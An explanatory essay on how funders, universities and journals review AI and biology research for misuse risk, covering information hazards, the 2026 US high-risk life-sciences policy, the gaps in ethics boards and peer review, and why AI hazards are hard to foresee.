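# Risk review of AI research before funding and publication

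## What it means to review research for risk before funding or publication

A risk review examines a planned research project or a finished paper for the harm its results could do, especially if people misuse them. Funders, universities, governments, journals and conferences carry out these reviews while they can still withhold something, usually a grant or publication. Biologists have faced these reviews for decades, because a method for studying a dangerous virus can also help someone who wants to spread one. The practice is much newer in AI research, where most review procedures date from 2020 or later.

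Research security rules and journal rules on the use of AI in writing sound similar to risk review, but neither covers what a reader could do with the results. Research security rules guard against foreign interference by checking who else employs or pays the people on a project and which institutions abroad they work with. A project can pass every such check and still produce a tool for attacking hospitals. Journal rules on AI concern how authors produced a manuscript. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) reports that many journals now ask authors to declare where and how AI helped them. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who send unchecked chatbot output to arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, risk a year's suspension.

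Export controls come closer to risk review, since they cover technical data as well as goods. But Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the controls generally exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. A company can even have a reason to publish a sensitive result, because publication may free the result from the controls.

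### Dual-use research and its hazards

Dual-use research is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm. The glossary of the World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines it in biological terms, as peaceful work that could yield knowledge, methods or products that someone could deliberately misuse to endanger people, animals, plants or the environment. It also states that the principles apply to other sciences.

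The definition of "dual-use" is very wide. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states that scientific knowledge is commonly dual-use, so a reviewer who applied the label literally would have to read nearly everything. Biologists therefore use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. Any review of more than a handful of projects needs a similar screening criterion, a rule for deciding which projects or papers to examine more closely.

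In a hypothetical case, a university group wants to train a language model to find security flaws in old, widely used software so that the volunteers who maintain it can fix them. The group plans to publish a paper, its code and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model.

The weights are a security hazard, meaning a risk that code, data, models or results help someone attack people, systems or infrastructure. A criminal could run the model against a company's unpatched servers without understanding the paper. The paper itself may be an information hazard. The standard definition of that term, from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The two overlap heavily, since a description of an attack is both.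 But an artefact can do damage without informing anyone, and knowledge can do damage without any attack.

Bostrom's paper is a catalogue of more than twenty types, and three of them fit AI research well.

- A **data hazard** lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. Weights and working code are the nearest equivalents in AI.
- An **idea hazard** needs no such detail. Bostrom's example is the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough to set others to work on it. If the software group reports that a small, cheap model finds flaws as well as an expert does, a capable reader can set out to build another one.
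- An **attention hazard** arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and a paper that singles out the best of them shortens the search.

AI researchers have begun to use this vocabulary about their own work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited training in biology perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. In the impact statement, which describes the paper's possible effects on society, the authors call this finding an attention hazard. They defend publishing it because hiding the result would hold back governance and training, and they give only aggregate results, with no operational detail. Their label is debatable, because a demonstration that novices can now do expert work looks at least as much like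 an idea hazard, and leaving out operational detail does little to reduce that kind of hazard.

Marginal risk, the harm a publication makes possible beyond what existing information and tools already allow, is the right quantity to assess. On Bostrom's account of attention hazards, it can be above zero even when everything in the publication was already public, which complicates the common defence of publication that the information is already available. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the secrecy infers that the secret is worth having.

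Bostrom's typology cannot settle whether to publish, because he set aside how common and serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. WHO's glossary makes a similar distinction between a hazard, which is anything with the potential to cause harm, and a risk, which also takes likelihood and consequences into account. A reviewer has to identify hazards and assess their likelihood and consequences, and identifying them is usually easier.

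### Four points at which a review can act

Reviewers can step in when researchers propose a project, while the work is under way, when the researchers submit a paper, and when they release the results. At each later stage, reviewers know more about the work but can change less of it.

At the proposal stage the software group has no model yet, and a funder can still change almost anything. It can ask the group to train only on flaws that maintainers have already repaired, to bring in a security specialist, or to remove the promise of open weights from the grant agreement. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a review of this kind that they built at Stanford University, and they give two reasons for holding it at this stage. The first is that researchers have not yet settled their decisions about data, models and evaluation. The second is that funding is a rare source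 of leverage in a university, where most AI projects go ahead without any ethics board's approval but researchers are often looking for money. The weakness of reviewing this early is that nobody knows what the model will be able to do, and the reviewers are reading a description by people who want the grant.

Suppose a research group is training a model to find software flaws, and six months into the project the model turns out to write working attack programs too. The group can still restrict access to the model, stop training, warn the software's maintainers or drop part of the plan, but its funding terms may limit these options. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, describes a team that discovers halfway through a project that parts of it are risky to publish, when its funding depends on publishing all of it. For the life sciences, WHO's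 *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards in place throughout a project and changing them in response to unexpected findings. Unless the grant provides for a mid-project check, only the researchers are in a position to notice that anything has changed.

Some researchers notice the risk in their own work and act on it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a security paper on self-spreading malware driven by AI. Its authors call the work dual-use because the methods that demonstrate the threat could also help someone build it. They told several Canadian government bodies what they had found. By their account, those conversations shaped how they contained the experiments and arranged review before publication, who would get access, and what they published.

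By the time a paper is submitted, the experiments are over and the model exists. An editor or conference committee can ask the software group to cut a method, leave out the attack programs or add a discussion of misuse, and can reject the paper if the group refuses. But rejection doesn't undo the training, and the group can submit the paper to another journal. Submission rules also sometimes press researchers to release material they consider risky. In another of the Partnership on AI's scenarios, a team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper because its policy requires all data to be public.

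Before release, the group still has to decide who gets what, and when. It could publish the paper, send the code only to the maintainers, and either withhold the weights or offer them through managed access, which means releasing them only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. It could also delay everything until the maintainers have repaired the worst flaws. These measures do not all reduce the same hazard. Withholding the weights reduces the data hazard, but the idea hazard arises as soon as the paper is published.

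Wasil and colleagues point out that researchers who withhold information can still release it later, but can't take it back once it is released. This is a reason for caution when reviewers are deeply uncertain, but not a conclusive one, because withholding has drawbacks from the first day. One that Wasil and colleagues mention is that outside safety researchers will not find flaws in a model they cannot examine.

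### Why ethics boards and peer review miss these risks

Universities already have bodies that examine research before it starts. In the United States these are the institutional review boards (IRBs), but they will not catch a project like the software group's, because they exist to protect the people a study is done on. The federal regulation behind them, the Common Rule, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information, either by dealing with that person or by using identifiable private material. Training a model on computer code involves no human subject in this sense. Even when a project uses identifiable information about people, HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) exempts secondary research on that information if it is publicly available, as much AI training data is.

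Even if a study involved a human subject, the board would not review later uses of the model. Under the regulation, a board weighing risks against benefits "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The example given is the effect of research on public policy, which suggests that the drafters wanted to stop boards from blocking studies whose conclusions might be unwelcome. The clause also covers misuse. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) accordingly describes IRBs as deliberately excluding the dangers of research findings from review, often because they are legally required to.

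*Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, found that machine learning projects typically go before an ethics board when they involve human annotators or subjects, and that reviews of wider effects on society are rare. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that IRBs were historically uncommon in computer science but have become more common as more AI research involves people or their data.

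SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on protecting research subjects, dissents in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. It argues that boards should identify and try to minimize risks to living people who are not a study's subjects but whom the study exposes to harm. It says that many boards regularly do so, and that worries about overreach do not justify ignoring such people. This would help a bystander, such as someone whose messages appear in a participant's phone data. It is harder to apply to the unknown victims of a stranger who downloads a model two years later, and a committee's recommendation does not remove the clause on long-range effects.

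Peer review fails for a different reason. Referees judge whether a paper is correct, new and important, and a dangerous paper can be all of these. They also reward complete methods, working code and reproducible results, which make misuse easier. Editors can add a separate check for harm, and many in the life sciences do, but WHO notes that these checks are voluntary and uneven, with no international standard for weighing the risks of dual-use work against its benefits. Some AI conferences, including NeurIPS, now ask authors to address the possible harms of their work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and argues that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for certain risks, particularly biological ones, so publishing and peer review need rethinking.

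### Preprints

Even careful peer review comes too late if the paper is already public. AI researchers commonly post a preprint, a version that no referee has seen, and arXiv has long been the main place to do this in computer science, mathematics and physics. Volunteer moderators look at each submission before it appears, but they do not referee it. arXiv lists grounds for rejection such as scholarly standards, originality and format, but does not list harmful use. Once a paper is posted, it is part of the permanent record, and arXiv considers removing it only if the person who posted it had no legal right to do so.

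In October 2025 arXiv announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that it would consider review articles and position papers in computer science only after they pass peer review elsewhere. arXiv was responding to a flood of surveys that were probably machine-written. The Decoder reported that the change does not affect ordinary research papers.

Conferences accept the practice. The 2026 paper template of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, includes a setting for preprints, which authors may distribute freely as long as they do not name the conference. Full papers for that year's meeting were due on 6 May, and NeurIPS scheduled its decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later. The software group could have posted its paper on 7 May with links to the code and the weights. If it had, a referee who warned of a risk in July would have been asking for changes to files that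 people had already been downloading for two months.

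## How the United States reviews risky biology before funding it

A funder can review a proposal's risks before there is anything to post as a preprint. The US government has built the most detailed review of this kind in any field, for research on pathogens. The current rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), apply to anyone who seeks or receives federal money for the life sciences.

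The policy mainly targets gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen or toxin in ways that make it more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect new hosts. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, gives the usual reasons for such work, which are to help scientists predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and develop countermeasures. The government now refuses to pay for gain-of-function research that it classes as dangerous, and a federal board must review any research that might fall into that class.

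### From lists of pathogens to seven outcomes

The government published its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, during a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Under it, agencies looked for projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could produce one of seven listed effects. A 2014 policy made universities responsible for identifying such projects, and a 2017 framework added a separate review for pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

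A May 2024 policy merged these rules and lengthened the lists. COGR, an association of American research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the agents, toxins and types of experiment that need review, and puts substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators.

The 2024 policy had little time to work. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, planned to apply it from 6 May 2025 (NIH, 2025). That same week, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Agriculture Department (USDA) told its grantees in a notice that the order's definitions superseded the ones it had been preparing to use.

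The 2026 policy covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage materials, rather than a fixed list of agents. A mould that rots stored grain therefore qualifies. A project comes under the policy because it might produce one of seven broad outcomes, which follow the executive order. Roughly, these include making an agent more harmful, better at spreading or surviving, able to affect different hosts, or better at getting past immunity, medicines or detection. They also include making hosts more vulnerable and recreating an agent that no longer exists.

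To meet the definition, research must involve an outcome on the list and also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to something like public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. These consequences can include an information hazard, so a reviewer can count harm from someone misusing the published results as well as harm from an escape from the laboratory.

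The argument for dropping the list is that a list can only name agents people already know about. The 2026 policy also prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody would have put those on a list in 2012. But a researcher can check a list in a minute, while the new criterion requires them to forecast a result and then its effect on society.

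That forecast also determines whether the government can pay for the work. If research seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has "a substantial risk" of achieving it, it is dangerous gain-of-function research and no federal agency may fund it. If it "could potentially" produce one, it is potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after the board's review. An outcome counts as "potential" only if experts in the field should expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define how likely an outcome must be for the risk to count as substantial.

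### From the attestation to the board

Suppose a microbiologist wants federal money to study how tuberculosis bacteria survive a new drug. Before submitting the proposal, the microbiologist must decide whether the work meets either definition and sign an attestation confirming the answer. The microbiologist must consider biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, though the policy does not explain what "epistemic" risks are.

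If the investigator thinks the experiments might produce one of the seven outcomes, the university's institutional review entity becomes involved. This is a committee of at least five people who know enough life science to judge the work and have no conflict of interest in it. The policy encourages but does not require universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. The committee and the investigator must write an initial risk-benefit analysis together before the proposal goes to the funder.

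A designated university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the university's applications are accurate and truthful. The university also attests that someone has evaluated each life sciences proposal, including those whose investigators found nothing to declare.

The funding agency reads the attestations for every proposal it is considering and looks for risky projects that the universities missed. If it is interested in the tuberculosis project, it asks for two longer documents, a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiments that keep them from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. It must also set out safeguards, such as cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory, and notice to a journal before the group submits a manuscript. Asking for these documents only at this stage is sensible because most proposals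 fail for ordinary reasons, and researchers would otherwise write mitigation plans for projects that never happen.

The agency sends both documents to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole federal government. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, says the board replaces a system in which funding agencies reviewed such projects themselves. Its members are to be officials and experts in fields ranging from molecular biology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies can share what they know.

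The board has 90 days from receiving the documents to make its recommendation, but this deadline applies only "to the extent practicable". Agency heads can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days, if the work responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. In either case, the funding agency makes the final decision.

The board is not independent of the government. The funding agencies set it up, some of its members are government officials, and the President's office gives the implementation plans final clearance. But the board is separate from the programme staff who want to fund a project, whose conflict of interest probably matters most at this stage.

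The board's task is also narrower than "risk-benefit assessment" suggests. It reviews a project to make sure that the work does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Under a footnote to that definition, reviewers should weigh the project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm to society. An experiment that may lead to a treatment could therefore be allowed while another with the same hazard is banned.

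### Checks after the award

At least once a year, the university's committee checks that the tuberculosis group is following its mitigation plan and that the plan still fits the work. If the risk rises, the group should stop and notify the committee, the designated official and the agency, so they can decide whether to change the plan or order another review. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the group must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

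The 24-hour rule also applies to federally funded projects that the board never saw. Investigators must evaluate their work throughout the project and stop if it starts to meet the definition of potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

An investigator or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties apply to deliberately false attestations and to failures to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had anticipated, so an honest mistake can be enough. Every award must also include a term that makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay. The law firm Butler Snow's briefing *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* discusses the resulting legal risk under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain federal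 money through false statements.

An attestation system is most likely to fail when a researcher attests that there is nothing to review. The board may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. They are the right ones to sample, because the only other outside check on a mistaken "no" is the funding agency's reading. But the policy sets no minimum, and even if the board audits the full 25%, a wrong attestation has a 75% chance of not being audited that year.

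These rules apply through the terms of grants. A university that receives federal life sciences money must evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and must report any privately funded work that meets either definition to its main federal funder each year. An institution without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties, apart from a programme covering certain listed agents and toxins. An interagency group is to look at ways to cover privately funded research, but according to the policy, stopping all such work would take new legislation.

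### How the policy treats computation

The policy does not prohibit in silico research, meaning biological research done entirely by computer, unless an entity of concern is involved. Such research includes building models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify in the laboratory an agent that results from in silico research, if that agent would meet the definition of dangerous or potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

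Research involves an entity of concern if it is done in a country of concern, or if an institution or individual of concern does it abroad. The government is to publish lists of these countries, institutions and individuals. The only ban on pure computation is therefore a research security rule, which applies regardless of what the model can do.

Suppose a university group trains a model that designs new biological agents and posts the weights. Federal money can pay for all of this work because no foreign partner is involved. If the group later applies for a grant to make one of the designs in a laboratory, the policy covers that proposal. If a company with no federal funding downloads the model and makes the design instead, the policy does not require federal review of the project at any stage.

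It is less clear whether the university group has to attest to anything before it trains the model. The policy does not "prohibit" such work, but that does not make the work exempt. All life sciences research at a federally funded institution must be evaluated against the definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics as life science. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) accordingly states that the policy applies to in silico research as well as to work in living organisms and test tubes. However, both definitions concern research "with a biological agent", and a sequence in a computer file is not obviously one. A cautious university will probably collect the attestation anyway.

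It is reasonable to regulate individual AI-generated designs when they reach the laboratory. As the Congressional Research Service notes, someone has to synthesise and test a design before anyone knows whether it works, and many may not. This argument is weaker for a model with public weights, because any number of people can use it to generate designs, including people who will never apply for a federal grant.

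The 2024 policy also left computational work outside mandatory review, but it encouraged institutions to voluntarily oversee computational research that could produce models directly enabling the design of a dangerous agent. The 2026 policy has no such recommendation. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this group as an oversight body, but the policy gives it no power over any project.

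The government separately requires a check when a digital design is turned into physical DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and others had asked Congress to make such screening mandatory for everyone. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools. It also reports the National Institute of Standards and Technology's warning that current screening tools could miss novel sequences designed by AI.

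### What authors and journals have to do

The rules on publication are much lighter than those on funding. Authors must describe the precautions they took only if a journal advises them to identify covered research in their cover letters. They must then also describe any limits the grant placed on information and the status of the university committee's review.

Journals have no obligations under the policy. It suggests that they "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and that editors "could consider" a stricter review than ordinary refereeing. A funder can go further and require a research group to alert a journal in advance, by putting this in the mitigation plan that the group accepts as a condition of its award. That only helps with projects that somebody flagged at the start. Universities must also avoid releasing information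 that would compromise national security or the safety of research, but the policy does not specify who decides whether a particular manuscript would do so.

### The dispute over the wording

The government presents the policy as a simplification. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the earlier rules as multiple, complex and subjective, and the new policy as "a single, clear standard" that will restore public trust. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, explained the policy in an opinion article that Nextgov quotes, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risk, and that the government will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for doing so.

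Many scientists, including some who wanted tighter rules, dispute that the policy on risky pathogen research is clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has advocated stricter controls on this research, as saying that the ways agencies could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the policy's purpose was to "put a chill" on research related to infectious diseases.

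The American Society for Microbiology objected to the breadth of the categories. In a statement reported by CIDRAP, the society argued that shutting down research in them would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious disease and respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to bring other countries up to American standards, but said that at home the government should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, which offers some reassurance to a company with a vaccine in trials but less to a laboratory doing basic research that might lead to a vaccine in ten years.

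The critics are mostly right that the policy is vague, though the government is right that one policy and one board are simpler than four overlapping documents. Whether a project is banned or reviewable depends on the difference between "a substantial risk" and "could potentially", and the benefits of countermeasures can shift that line. The policy also contradicts itself. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose research has the potential to be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. The policy also states that a risk mitigation plan is "not a plan on how to allow for" potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but an investigator must submit one to get that research funded.

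The policy's vague wording is a bigger problem because its penalties are heavy. An investigator who is unsure whether to declare a project risks five years without funding if they don't, and faces two rounds of analysis and a three-month wait for the board if they do. They can avoid both by choosing another topic. Gronvall's claim about the policy's intention is hard to test, but these incentives could discourage research as she describes, whatever the drafters intended.

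Being more open about past decisions would help researchers learn what counts as too risky. *High Risk Research*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the health department should publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of this research. The new board must report publicly on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. How useful these reports are will depend on whether they give reasons for the recommendations.

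### The projects suspended in 2025 and the missing guidance

The seven outcomes have already affected some researchers. After the executive order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research with due dates after 7 May 2025. In June, it gave its grantees until the 30th to search their own portfolios for projects that met the order's definition and that NIH had not already found.

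As a result, 40 projects were suspended, according to 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Critics cite these cases as evidence that the rules catch low-risk research. The tuberculosis projects may have been caught because resistance to treatment is among the outcomes the rules cover, and tuberculosis research routinely studies resistance. The requirement of serious harm to society should exclude many such projects, but only if reviewers apply it strictly. The full review that would test this is not yet operating.

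All 40 flagged projects are still paused, and under NIH's notice of 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, they will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The government will lift the suspension once agencies have published their guidance and the review mechanisms exist.

Under the policy, agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and they have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance fitted to their own missions. The board was due by 18 October. No agency appears to have published its guidance so far. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that includes notices from as late as 16 November, still has NIH's requirements under this policy on its watchlist. NIH was much quicker with the DNA screening policy, issuing guidance on 13 November, eight days after the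 White House released the policy.

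## Why the hazards of AI research are hard to list in advance

Under the American biology policy, a reviewer starts with a biological agent and considers seven things that might happen to it. The seven are vaguely worded, but the reviewer at least knows what they apply to. A microbiologist who wants to study the tuberculosis bacterium knows whom it infects and which drugs stop it. An AI researcher who wants to study a new training method has no comparable facts to look up and may not know who will use the method or what for.

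This difficulty is real, but it varies a great deal from one kind of AI research to another.

### Two proposals and one criterion

In one invented proposal, a university group wants to develop a method for training a language model to the same standard with a tenth of the text. In another, a group wants to build a test of whether chatbots help people with dangerous biology. Virologists would write 300 questions, with correct answers for marking, on subjects such as changing which hosts a virus can infect.

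The definitions in the U.S. Government policy, read literally, cover neither project, because neither group will work with a biological agent. To use the biologists' approach, a reviewer has to read the definitions more broadly and ask whether the results could help someone else bring about one of the seven outcomes and cause serious harm to society. The reviewer can keep the policy's standard of likelihood, which is based on what experts would expect.

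The possible outcomes of the biology test are clear from its questions, so a reviewer can assess it in an afternoon by reading all 300 and picking out any whose answer would teach a reader something useful and hard to find. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a page of advice for people on the organisation's biosecurity course, describes two ways such a test can backfire. Malicious users could run it to find out which model suits them best, or use it as a guide to extracting harmful answers. The project therefore needs closer review. Because the risk comes from access to the test, the group can reduce it by keeping the questions and answers private, offering them to AI developers through managed access and publishing only the scores. A test made of textbook questions would pass the same criterion, even if it mentioned viruses.

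The reviewer cannot determine whether experts would expect the training method to help someone make a pathogen more harmful. It might, because it makes training cheaper for everyone, including a group that wants a biology assistant without safeguards, but faster chips and better textbooks could also help such a group. If the reviewer counts such remote contributions, every project on training needs review, and if not, none does. The proposal doesn't help the reviewer decide whether to count them, because the researchers would describe their plans in the same words either way.

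A well-informed reviewer might still find one specific hazard. Some developers of biological AI models leave certain viral sequences out of the training data to make the model worse at tasks someone could misuse. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that this worked for several models without harming their general performance, but that other people can restore the missing abilities by putting the data back. If the new method also works on biological models, restoring those abilities might take far fewer sequences. This is speculation, but the group could test it. The reviewer would find this hazard by knowing how a particular safeguard works, and no list of outcomes would supply that knowledge.

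### What makes general research hard to screen

The training method falls outside the criterion mainly because it is general. A later user decides what it is for, and that use may have little to do with the original one. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gives the example of software that classifies the sentiment of a text. Developers built it to assess product reviews, and others later used it to predict suicidal intent.

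Other fields also produce general methods. *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, a book chapter on research ethics, argues that harms are hard to predict for most research, so almost all of it could count as dual-use. Listing the misuses of a new regression technique is as impractical for a statistician as listing those of a training method is for an AI researcher. AI differs in its short path from research to application, which Boyarskaya and colleagues mention. This leaves less time for anyone to notice a bad use before it becomes common.

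Some abilities appear only in larger models. Hanke and colleagues write that abilities such as coming up with ideas for biological weapons emerge unintentionally in general-purpose AI. A university group can test its method on the largest model it can afford and accurately report finding nothing alarming. A company might then use the method on a model a thousand times larger. The funder can require the group to test what it builds, but it has no control over the company.

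Harm can also come from a combination of systems that look safe separately. Developers are connecting biological models to automated laboratories and to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves. According to Hanke and colleagues, this creates a rapid cycle in which software designs something, a machine makes and tests it, and the results improve the next design. The people who built the model, the agent and the laboratory could each truthfully attest that their own part does little harm. Biologists also combine other people's tools, but software is much easier to connect.

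The risk of a published result can change after publication. Tools for exploiting a virus's genome improve, even though the genome itself does not become deadlier. The same instructions and code for turning a chatbot into a hacking agent may achieve nothing with this year's free models and a great deal with next year's. Hanke and colleagues mention a related case, in which developers keep a model's weights private but publish its code and sensitive training data. Someone could retrain the model from these, perhaps with help from AI agents, so withholding the weights protects less as agents improve. Risk can also fall, for instance when maintainers repair the flaws an attack depends on. Either change makes a reviewer's decision outdated, and a committee that wanted to allow for this would have to set a date to review it again.

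Overlooking a hazard in AI research can have serious consequences because models are so easy to copy. This ease of copying is often also given as a reason why hazards are hard to specify, but it only affects the consequences of missing one. Someone who reads a dangerous virology paper still needs materials, equipment and skill, while someone who downloads a model already has a working system. Hanke and colleagues note that developers can't add safeguards to open weights after release or monitor how people use them. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

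Other harms are too diffuse to trace to a paper. Wasil and colleagues argue that AI findings can add to the risk of catastrophe by creating hype and pushing companies to race each other. They think the release of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, probably helped similar models spread, partly through publicity. They also suggest that the Chinchilla paper, on how a model's performance depends on its size and training data, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful models. These effects are plausible, but a reviewer could not have estimated them from a proposal, and the same papers helped honest researchers. Biology reviewers do not try to assess harms of this kind either, and nobody stops a sequencing project because it might intensify competition between drug companies. A funder could reasonably leave diffuse harms out of a screening criterion and deal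 with them through general policy, provided it admits the omission.

Safety research is hard to screen by topic. To find out whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack, researchers have to ask it to, and sometimes they have to build a controlled version of the dangerous thing. A rule that flagged every proposal mentioning pathogens or malware would catch a biology test of this kind but miss a training method that could affect far more people.

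### What researchers foresee about their own work

Any criterion for risk review depends on researchers being able to predict what their work might do. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities, nine of whom worked in AI or a closely related area. All 20 thought it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 described at least one time their own research had produced some, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none.

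The interviewees had several reasons for not looking for hazards. Some thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that a research prototype was too obscure for anyone to misuse. Others relied on their university's ethics board, which does not review effects on society. Junior researchers expected their supervisors to have spotted any problem, while several professors believed that ethics courses had prepared the students.

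Colleagues sometimes raised a possible problem in conversation, but the interviewees often dealt with consequences only after they had built something and tested, released or published it. One interviewee released a demonstration of a language system, expecting the usual small audience, and people sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project.

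These interviews are better evidence that researchers neglect to consider consequences than that the consequences are unforeseeable. Do and colleagues use "unintended consequences" to include effects that a researcher could have foreseen but did not consider. Their sample is small, and they chose people whose applied work could reach the public, so the figures do not describe computer science as a whole. But if much of the problem is neglect, a form that makes researchers consider consequences might help even when it cannot tell them which hazards to look for. The interviewees said they considered consequences only when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. Some called the resulting statements superficial, and one pointed out that grant applicants have a strong incentive to describe their impact positively.

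Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 preprints of papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020, the first year the conference asked for impact statements, to see what researchers write when they have to address the impact of their work. Some authors treated theoretical work as exempt. Others discussed harm only as something that malicious users or careless engineers might cause, or assumed that research on defending models against attack must be good. In one statement, researchers acknowledged that a method might fail in extreme circumstances but promised that this would bring no "negative ethical or societal consequences".

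The study does not count how often each pattern occurred, and its 35 papers, which happened to be online before a workshop deadline, are not a random sample. Its authors suspect that what they call failures of imagination explain much of the trouble. They also cite a problem that more imagination would not remove, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in the 1980s. People cannot foresee a technology's social effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive.

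### A drug-design model and some bad code

In 2022, researchers showed that an AI model of a kind normally used to design medicines could propose poisons instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in cancer drug discovery, reports that the model generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new structures that the model predicted would be more toxic. The researchers never made any of the molecules. They published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail.

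The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model. It did not show that the new molecules were poisonous, because nobody tested them. Reviewers using a topic-based criterion would have missed this hazard, since the model's purpose was medical. The hazard was hard to notice only for people who thought of the project as medicine. A reviewer who asked whether a tool for designing useful molecules could also design harmful ones would probably have found it.

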